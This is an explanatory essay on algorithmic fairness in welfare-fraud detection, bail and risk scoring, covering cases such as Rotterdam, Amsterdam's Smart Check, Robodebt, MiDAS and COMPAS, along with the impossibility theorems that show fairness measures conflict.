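Because the model trained only on people who had been investigated, investigating a group more often would not necessarily raise its scores, as the weapon searches show. The scores would depend on how the city chose whom to investigate. If tips about women were usually accurate and campaigns aimed at young men mostly found nothing, the model would associate women with cheating even if both sexes cheated equally often. The city retrained the model each year on new investigations, including those the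 model had selected, so a mistaken association could affect the next year's data.

Rotterdam accepted the journalists' general findings and agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had written code to check whether some groups were flagged too often but never ran it. The city paused the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors warned of biased results and the childcare benefits scandal had made fraud profiling a national issue. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, dates the model's final end to 2023 and argues that examining the input categories would have revealed the bias before the city used the model.

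The random checks could have given Rotterdam a fairer test, as random tax audits did in the United States, but the city mixed them with cases from tips and campaigns when it trained the model.

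## From a wrong score to a serious harm: exposure, official use and appeal

A wrong flag in Rotterdam could lead to a request for bank statements or to a search of the person's home, and either would count as one false positive. To estimate harm from an error rate, an analyst also needs to know how often the system scores each person, how badly a mistake harms that person, and how likely someone is to correct it in time.

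### Two families with the same error rate

A simple formula combines these quantities:

expected harm per year = n × e × d × c

Here n is the number of times a year the system scores a family, e is the chance that a score leads to a wrong decision, d is the chance that the correction comes too late, and c is the harm if it does.

This example uses invented figures. A welfare office runs fraud checks, and each check wrongly stops the payments of 2% of honest families. Staff correct 20% of these mistakes within two weeks and 70% within three months. One family has savings to last three months, and a second has enough for two weeks. A family that runs out of money loses its home, at a cost of $6,000. The second family's working hours keep changing, and each change triggers another check.

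| | Savings for three months | Savings for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per year (n) | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of a wrong decision at each check (e) | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that the correction comes too late (d) | 30% | 80% |
| Cost if it does (c) | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $36 | $384 |

These families face the same false positive rate, yet the second can expect to lose more than ten times as much. Extra checks multiply its expected loss by four, and its smaller savings multiply it by another 2.7. If faster appeals let staff fix 60% of mistakes within two weeks, the second family's expected loss would halve, as it would if developers halved the model's error rate.

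The same reasoning applies to race, because White households in the United States typically have far more wealth than Black households. Much of that wealth is in houses and pensions, which families can't spend within a fortnight, so the gap in ready cash may be larger or smaller than the gap in wealth. But a system with the same error rates for Black and White families would probably still do more harm to Black families, and the difference in wealth would account for that part of the racial gap in harm.

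### Who gets scored most often

Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that automated job screening mainly affects applicants for low-paid work. Employers use one-way video interviews and personality games to hire shop staff and call-centre workers, but rarely to hire the psychologists and software engineers who build such tools. Fairness measures don't detect this difference because they compare only the people screened by one system, and applicants for well-paid jobs are rarely among them.

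Some of these tools may measure very little. Narayanan cites a test by Bavarian journalists in which a video interview product gave a candidate a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. If many employers buy the same product, an applicant without a bookshelf will face the same mistake at each of them.

The claim about low-paid work is plausible, but Narayanan gives no figures for it. Testing it would require counting job applications by wage and type of screening. It also seems less likely to hold for software that sorts CVs, because employers also use it for professional jobs. For example, Derek Mobley, whose discrimination lawsuit against the software company Workday is the best-known American case of this kind, is a graduate who had worked in finance and IT.

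The evidence of unequal exposure is better in government than in hiring. The IRS audited people who claimed the tax credit for low earners almost five times as often as other taxpayers. Rotterdam's model scored only people on welfare, so better-off residents ran no risk from it. Neither case shows that exposure is also unequal in hiring.

### What judges did with a recommendation

A score can also do unequal harm because officials respond to it unequally. The clearest evidence comes from bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges decide whether arrested people wait for trial at home or in jail. A judge can set money bail, a sum the defendant must pay before leaving jail.

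Kentucky's judges already received a prediction of each defendant's risk when, in June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone rated low or moderate risk. Because the predictions stayed the same, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) could isolate the effect of the recommendation. It used about 142,000 cases to compare defendants who qualified for the recommendation with high-risk defendants, who did not.

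Before the change, judges spared about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants from money bail. The recommendation raised the rate among those who qualified by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Judges no longer gave similar treatment to Black and white defendants with the same score.

Black defendants had higher scores on average, so there would have been a gap even if every judge had followed the recommendation. Albright estimates that gap at 3.3 points, compared with an actual gap of 9.3 points.

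Most of the difference arose because some judges changed their behaviour more than others. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently, the extra benefit to white defendants shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less, by about 4 points for every 10-point increase in the Black share of their cases. Megan Stevenson had found much the same in an earlier study of Kentucky. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones, while white and Black defendants in the same county gained about equally.

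Albright suspects that the recommendation protected judges from political blame. Kentucky elects its judges, and if a defendant they release commits a violent crime, they can point to the legislature's advice. That protection may be weaker in a racially mixed county. The data fit this explanation, but judges in different counties differ in many other ways. Whatever the reason, an audit of the software would have missed the problem, because two defendants with the same score always got the same recommendation.

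Money bail then makes release depend on savings. Defendants pay in 17% of money bail cases in Wolfe County, compared with 99% in Hopkins County, according to KyPolicy's *Disparate Justice*. Those who cannot pay may lose their jobs, and detention raises their chances of a guilty verdict.

Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan ran an experiment to test whether a defendant's class changes how judges use a score. They gave judges descriptions of invented defendants, and gave some of them a risk estimate as well. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* reports the results.

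| Invented defendant | Chance of jail without a risk estimate | Chance of jail with one |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |

Judges were harder on the affluent defendant than on the poor one, but the reverse was true when they were given the risk estimate. They may have read poverty as an excuse for the crime until the estimate led them to treat it as a sign of future risk. The cases were hypothetical, so the size of the effect in a courtroom could be quite different.

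Judges also have good reasons to depart from a score. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that high risk scores lengthened sentences for serious crimes and low scores shortened them. But Narayanan notes that when judges override a score, it is often because the defendant is young and they think young people are less to blame, which a model that predicts reoffending doesn't take into account.

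### Are human decisions any fairer?

Unequal decisions by software are a reason to prefer people only if people do better. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) make the best-known case that people do not. They trained a model on New York City bail records and simulated letting it decide whom to jail. The simulated policy cut crime by up to 24.8% without changing the number of people jailed, or cut the jail population by 42.0% without increasing crime. (The version published in 2018 gives 24.7% and 41.9%.) The policy could achieve these gains while also significantly reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail.

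There is room for improvement partly because judges respond to details that do not predict anything. Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk, as Courthouse News reported.

Other work on the same city is less favourable to software. Any such comparison has to deal with selective labels, since court records can't show how defendants whom judges jailed would have behaved if released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, addressed this using the city's nearly random assignment of cases to judges. If a judge released everyone, that judge's cases would show how often defendants overall miss court or get arrested again. No judge does, so the researchers estimated this rate by extrapolating from the most lenient judges. They could then compare the treatment of Black and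 white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) applied the method to a simulated algorithm that did not receive race as an input and released 73% of people, the same share as the judges.

| Who decides | White–Black gap in release rates | Gap among defendants with equal misconduct potential |
|---|---|---|
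| New York City judges | 6.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Simulated algorithm | 10.4 points | 7.9 points |

By this measure the algorithm was more unequal than the judges, but most of its racial gap was among defendants who would have missed court or been arrested again. The study's estimates imply that the algorithm would have released about 65% of the white defendants in that group and 49% of the Black ones. Among defendants who would have done neither, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The algorithm therefore treated the two groups unequally mainly by being too lenient towards white defendants, rather than by jailing harmless Black defendants.

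The two results are compatible. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a city could choose to use better prediction to jail fewer people, including fewer Black and Hispanic people. Arnold and colleagues showed that a model built only to predict misconduct, at the existing release rate, does not narrow the gap by itself. Both results come from simulations in which the software makes the final decision. Kentucky's experience is a reason to doubt that real judges would produce either result.

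Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They inferred from the answers that even a short stay does such grave harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. They concluded that no existing tool can identify people that dangerous. If they are right, the threshold for jail is too low for everyone, and equalising error rates between groups would not fix that.

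### Proving a computer wrong

The remaining part of the formula is the chance that nobody corrects a mistake in time. Narayanan points out that appeals need staff, and cutting staff is often the reason for automating. Welfare agencies have repeatedly used flawed data to accuse people and left them to prove their innocence. This can happen without machine learning. Of the systems in the Netherlands, Australia, Michigan and South Africa, only the Dutch one used it.

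#### The Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model, trained on past cases, to choose which claims officials should check. O’Sullivan (2026) writes in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that the system penalised dual nationality and low income, and that the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud.

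O'Sullivan's description of the scandal as a model carrying out a narrow instruction to recover money puts too much of the blame on the model. Many accusations began when officials investigated whole childcare agencies and their customers. The worst losses came from an all-or-nothing reading of the law, under which a missing receipt or a small unpaid contribution could mean repaying a full year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Even a perfectly accurate model would have exposed families with trivial mistakes to these repayment demands.

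Parents had to show that their claims were correct, often without knowing what they had supposedly done wrong. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld this strict reading of the law until 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. It promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, and by 2025 it had recognised roughly 40,000 parents.

#### Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures, so the welfare agency divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as what the person had earned every fortnight.

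Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. The annual total is A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. The student therefore appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Someone who earned the same total in equal fortnightly amounts would not get a false debt. The rule therefore went wrong most often for people with casual or seasonal work, even though it used no information about class or race.

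The agency expected people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of that. Some of these people probably did owe money, but averaging could not establish which of them did or how much they owed.

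A royal commission in 2023 called Australia's Robodebt scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government has refunded or cancelled the scheme's debts and paid A$112 million in compensation under the first settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

#### Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used a rule-based system called MiDAS to make fraud findings between 2013 and 2015. The software checked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported, and sometimes spread earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over a year. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the software could record a finding of fraud.

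The penalty was four times the disputed sum, plus interest, and the state took the money from wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned of the accusation when their tax refund did not arrive.

The state later reversed about 85% of the roughly 40,000 findings that the software had made alone. In an earlier, smaller review, the figure was 93%. The state also reversed about 44% of some 22,600 findings in which staff had played a part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but staff involvement was evidently a weak safeguard. Altogether the state had wrongly accused more than 40,000 people. It refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to a further $20 million settlement.

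#### South Africa

In the South African case, people were refused help rather than accused of fraud. The Social Relief of Distress grant, which began in 2020, pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people with almost no income. Under regulations made in 2022, people could apply only through an online form, and software checked each applicant against bank accounts and government databases.

The checks could count any bank deposit as income, including a loan or money received on someone else's behalf, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Despite the title, the checks are simple rules, not AI. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, when the government estimated the target group at about 18.3 million. The fall does not measure the number of mistakes, because some of it may reflect the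 limits that the same regulations set on who qualified.

Appeals were also online only. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organisations challenging the system, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, put the database error rate at 33% and the share of appeals rejected at 99%. These figures come from one side of a lawsuit, but if anything close to a third of refusals were wrong, a working appeal process should have reversed far more than 1% of those appealed.

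In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income limit in line with living costs and progressively increase the grant.

The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to Damons (2026) in *South Africa*. The judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online, and whether the government's kiosks were enough help.

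Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled by 25 November. About 8 million people now receive the SRD grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. A permanent replacement is on hold until the court rules.

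## Why one score can be fair by one measure and unfair by another

The Kentucky and New York bail studies looked at how defendants fared under judges and under software. The best-known dispute about risk scores in court is over whether the score itself is fair, and the two sides reached opposite conclusions from the same records.

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another offence. Its questionnaire covers past arrests, crime among friends and family, work, housing and drug use, but not race. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, concluded that the software was biased against Black defendants.

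The article opens with two petty thefts. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman, grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter and dropped them when a woman came running after her. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old White man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, shoplifted tools worth about the same amount. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for another theft. Any imperfect score will produce some pairs like this, so the charge of bias depends on the totals across all defendants.

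ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives those totals for people scored in 2013 and 2014. It counts a score of 5 or more as a flag and a new arrest within two years as the outcome.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

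Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as White ones. Among people who were arrested again, it failed to flag White defendants far more often than Black ones.

In its *Response to ProPublica*, the developer, Northpointe (now called equivant), "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. Its defence relied on the last row of the table, which shows that a flag was about equally likely to be right for either race, and slightly more likely for Black defendants. Anthony Flores and colleagues added that Black and White defendants with the same score were arrested again at about the same rate, so the score was roughly calibrated.

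The measures that the two sides used are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly, which is the false discovery rate. By that definition, Black defendants would have the lower figure, 37% against 41% for white defendants, and ProPublica would have had no complaint about it.

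### Criticisms of the data and the method

Northpointe objected that counting "medium" scores as flags inflated ProPublica's false positive rates. But when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to be wrongly flagged. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, also found large gaps at the higher threshold.

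ProPublica's table shows that Black defendants with a higher score were more likely to reoffend than White defendants with one (63% against 59%), because Black defendants started from a higher base rate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* wrongly concludes the opposite, on the grounds that a higher score raised the odds of a new arrest by a smaller factor for Black defendants (1.61) than for White defendants (2.23).

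The data also contained a serious mistake. ProPublica meant to leave out anyone it could not follow for two years, but it kept 998 such people because they had already been arrested again. Barenstein (2019) removed them in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, and the overall rate of new arrests fell from 45.1% to 36.2%. Precision fell to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for White defendants. The false positive rates did not change, because they count only people with no new arrest, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Northpointe had used the same files without noticing the mistake, and the correction slightly weakens its defence by widening the gap in precision from about 4 points to about 6.

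Differences in criminal history explain part of the gap in false positives. Chouldechova calculated that, among people with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, past offences and the current charge reduced the ratio to 1.7. The adjustment leaves out income, work and housing, although the questionnaire covers the last two, so these data do not show how much of the remaining gap is due to poverty.

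### Where the conflict comes from

Chouldechova showed that a gap like ProPublica's follows from ordinary arithmetic:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV is the positive predictive value, also called precision.

In a group of N people, the outcome is true for pN, and the system correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) people. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two numbers gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people for whom the outcome is not true gives the formula for the false positive rate.

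Suppose a system has a precision of 70% and detects 70% of true cases in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Outcome true (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Outcome not true | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 = 30% | 90 of 700 = 12.9% |

People without the outcome are more likely to be wrongly flagged in Group A because the group has more flags overall, including more wrong ones, and fewer people without the outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulated 20,000 people with these base rates and a calibrated score, and found no threshold that closed the gap in error rates.

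Removing the gap makes the system worse in another way. To bring Group A's false positive rate down to 12.9% at the same precision, the system could detect only 30% of Group A's true cases instead of 70%. Chouldechova estimated that the same approach in COMPAS would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest. If Group B's false positive rate rose to 30% instead, with detection still at 70%, only half of Group B's flags would be right. Whoever runs the system has to decide which gap to accept, as Amsterdam's officials did with a welfare-fraud model.

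This arithmetic isn't specific to race. The same conflict would arise in a fraud model if Group A were poor benefit claimants and Group B were better-off ones.

### What the theorems prove

Chouldechova's theorem applies when a system flags people whose scores pass a threshold. If two groups have different base rates and the flags are equally precise for both, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Perfect precision is also enough, even if the system misses some people, because when every flag is right, both groups have a false positive rate of zero.

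Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the people in each group who get a given score, the share for whom the outcome is true equals that score.
- Balance for the positive class: people for whom the outcome is true have the same average score in each group.
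- Balance for the negative class: people for whom the outcome is not true have the same average score in each group.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The example above shows why. Let y be the average score of people for whom the outcome is true, and x the average for everyone else. The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to the number of true cases, just as 100 people with a score of 30% should include 30 true cases. This gives two equations:

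Group A: 500x + 500y = 500

Group B: 700x + 300y = 300

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, so a panel of experts would face the same limit as software.

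Statistical parity conflicts with the other measures too. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ, no score can satisfy both parity and calibration, and a score that satisfies both parity and equal error rates contains no information about the outcome. It also proves that a system can pass any finite list of fairness tests and still fail another if the groups' data differ at all. This last result is less worrying than it sounds, because the proof counts almost any average difference between the groups as a possible failure, including differences that nobody would call unfair.

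### How severe the conflict has to be

The theorems leave open how large the gaps must be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answer this for yes-or-no outcomes and scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (A's share of true cases − A's share of other cases)

Imbalance is the gap between groups in the scores of people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the gap in outcomes between people with the same score. Both are weighted averages. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is either 1 or 0.

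In the example, Group A has 62.5% of the true cases and 41.7% of the others, a difference of 0.208. Treating the flag as a score with two values gives a mean squared error of 0.18, and multiplying the two gives a total of 0.0375. Only a third of this comes from the gap in false positive rates. The rest comes from people the system did not flag, who are not counted in precision. The outcome is true for 30% of them in Group A and 12.9% in Group B. The COMPAS data have a smaller gap of the same kind. Among defendants with low scores, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of White defendants had a new arrest.

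Halving the squared error would halve the total, so better prediction reduces the conflict between measures. Adjusting a model without making it more accurate only moves unfairness from one measure to another. When Elzayn and Goldin tried standard correction methods on the COMPAS data, reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and raise the total. But gaps in opposite directions cancel out in this formula, so the total can be small even when individual gaps are large.

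Researchers have found some ways around the theorems. Elzayn and Goldin constructed an example in which calibration and balance coexist because the outcome is a quantity, such as an amount of money, instead of a yes or no. Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar showed that a calibrated score can sometimes support decisions with equal error rates if designers impose the two requirements at different stages. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people respond to how a system treats them, a rule can in principle achieve both equal error rates and equal precision. By Chouldechova's formula, an imperfect system could do this only if it made the base rates equal or never flagged anyone wrongly, and a bail score seems unlikely to do either.

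### Should a score mean the same thing for everyone?

One argument for calibration is that it lets a judge interpret a score the same way for every racial group. If a 7 meant a 60% risk for one group and a 40% risk for another, the judge would have a reason to treat defendants with the same score differently by race.

Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that only one of eleven statistical measures, calibration, could be a requirement of fairness. He supports this with an example in which people are assigned at random to two rooms, and each person has a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the mark and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%.

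| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Expected heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

No method could predict better, and nobody has treated either room unfairly. Yet the rooms differ on every measure in the table except the base rate. So the measures can agree when base rates are equal, but they don't have to.

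In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply written with Eleonora Viganò and others. Each coin has its own true chance of landing heads, whereas a COMPAS score depends on how other people with similar answers behaved. If the questionnaire leaves out something that matters more for one group, the developer could have chosen better questions. This is a good reason not to apply the coin result directly to courts. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, so the coin example shows only that they do not prove it.

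Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel defend the related principle that people with similar risks should be treated similarly. *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, an announcement of two talks by Goel, warns that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. Suppose a court raises its threshold for jailing people from Group A from a 50% risk to 65% to reduce false positives. It would then release someone from Group A with a 60% risk and jail someone from Group B with a 55% risk. If people mostly offend near home, Group A's neighbourhoods would also suffer more of the resulting crime.

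But calibration is a weak safeguard, as Goel also says. In the version of the earlier example where a factory closure had raised defaults equally for both races in South, the lender that scored applicants by postcode alone would have scores calibrated by race. The scores would be calibrated even if the lender had thrown away income records that could have identified the reliable payers in South, most of whom are Black.

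The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a different problem, raised by Lily Hu, which is that everyone belongs to many groups and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all of them. For example, ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men whom COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with that rating. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. A Black woman could fairly object that her score did not mean the same thing as a Black man's.

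In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen questions whether calibration matters morally, since people do not usually think a lack of it makes hiring unfair. That may be because employers rarely have the figures to check for it. If one group's hires regularly outperformed another's, many people would suspect that the employer had held that group to a higher standard.

### The risk to people who would not reoffend

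A score can be equally precise for Black and white defendants and still have different false positive rates for the two groups. The false positive rate is the chance that a defendant who would not have reoffended is flagged as likely to reoffend. In Broward County, it was almost twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

Chouldechova connects the false positive rate to punishment. If a court added 12 months to the sentence of everyone COMPAS flags, the average increase for Black and White defendants who do not reoffend would differ by about 2.6 months, which is 12 months multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates.

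*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. Hellman considers a difference in this ratio a reason to suspect unfairness, but not unfair in itself. COMPAS wrongly flagged about three Black defendants for every two it missed, and about three White defendants for every four it missed. One would expect this pattern if the designers had worried less about jailing harmless Black people, but different base rates can also produce it. In the invented example, both groups have one false positive for each false negative, so the system passes Hellman's test despite its unequal false positive rates.

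Other philosophers defend the concern without demanding equal rates. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King argue that fairness requires caring equally about each group, and they treat unequal ratios as initial evidence that someone does not. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve that accuracy without an unreasonable loss of accuracy for others. Their standard fits the credit-score and asthma cases, where better records might improve accuracy, but it is harder to apply to COMPAS, which ranked defendants of both races about equally well.

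Equal error rates are a seriously flawed target because error rates depend on who enters the data. Suppose police arrest another 667 harmless people from Group A, and the system correctly gives them all low scores. It still wrongly flags the same 150 people, but now out of 1,167 harmless people instead of 500. Group A's false positive rate falls from 30% to 12.9%, the same as Group B's, and its base rate falls to 30% as well. The system now looks fair by every measure discussed here, though the only change is 667 pointless arrests. An auditor should therefore examine the arrests too, because matching error rates are not enough to clear a system.

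The choice of fairness measure may also depend on what an error does to someone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false positive rates for detention, equal false negative rates for a screening test that only leads to a second look, and calibration for a score that a doctor compares with a single threshold. This is a sensible starting point, but American courts use COMPAS for bail, sentencing and parole, so one score may have to meet several standards.

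### When the recorded base rates are suspect

Calibration and error rates are both calculated as if the recorded outcome were correct. ProPublica's outcome was a new arrest, which could be for something as minor as driving with an expired licence. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many people with no new arrest may therefore have committed another offence.

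Suppose 60% of people in each group reoffend. Police catch five sixths of the reoffenders in Group A, where they patrol heavily, and half of those in Group B. The recorded reoffending rates are then 50% for Group A and 30% for Group B, although the true rates are equal. A score calibrated to these records will rate Group A as riskier.

Both theorems still hold for arrests in this example. For actual offences the base rates are equal, so the theorems no longer rule out an imperfect score that is fair by all of these measures. This is little help to a court, because nobody can build or check such a score without knowing about the offences that police missed. In other cases, equal arrest rates could conceal a real difference in offending.

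The case for statistical parity is strongest here, because checking it requires no outcome data. If the groups behave identically, any gap in how often the system flags them is a mistake, even if the flags match arrests well. Chouldechova considers parity well suited to hiring and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

Hedden objects that even a system that predicted every outcome correctly would fail the parity test if real base rates differed between groups. A clinic that flagged equal shares of 60-year-olds and 85-year-olds for memory tests would miss much of the dementia in the older group. Where the records are unreliable, the real gap between groups may well lie somewhere between zero, as parity assumes, and the full recorded gap, as calibration assumes.

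Independent evidence can show roughly how much of a recorded gap is real. The random tax audits suggested that part of the gap in their case was real, while the health surveys in the Oakland study suggested that most of the gap there was not. Courts have no comparably good evidence about reoffending.

Some developers instead resample their data until the base rates match, but this does not reveal the true outcomes. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment in which Sariola and colleagues did this with hiring data. The result looked fair on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers checked it against data from an audit study.

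## Correcting a model for one measure and one group: Amsterdam's welfare experiment

Amsterdam tried a related correction on Smart Check, a model it had built to pick out welfare applications that needed investigating. The city found that the model was biased against migrants, adjusted the training data, and tested the corrected version on live applications in 2023.

Until then, caseworkers had decided which applications looked suspicious. Investigators could then demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out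 of debt collection.

### How Smart Check worked

The model scored each application using 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies for them, such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56 for further investigation. The city's entry in the national register of algorithms, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, describes three human steps after a flag. One employee checked whether the case needed investigating, so some wrong flags could be dropped at this step. A second employee investigated the remaining cases, and a third decided on the benefit.

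The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. The city admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement.

### One model, four verdicts

European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran tests written by Lighthouse Reports and returned the totals. These are the first model's results by nationality, which the city recorded instead of race.

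| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The base rates are not in the table, but the last two rows imply them. Because both count the same wrongly flagged people, dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group who did not need investigating:

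Dutch: 13.70 ÷ 25.86 = 53%, so the base rate is about 47%

Non-Dutch: 17.68 ÷ 43.88 = 40%, so the base rate is about 60%

The model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and their false positive share and false positive rate were both higher. But flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, so the false discovery rate points to bias against the Dutch. The high base rates also suggest that the table describes people staff had already chosen to investigate, rather than ordinary applicants.

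The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

### Why the city chose the false positive share

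Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share so that needless investigations would burden every group equally. It considered the false discovery rate too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's general guide for its developers, includes a decision tree that can lead to the same choice. If a flag can hurt people, the developer should compare false positives, and should divide them by group size if the concern is for everyone in the group. The handbook also mentions the practical advantage that this measure doesn't require knowing how many unflagged people should have been investigated.

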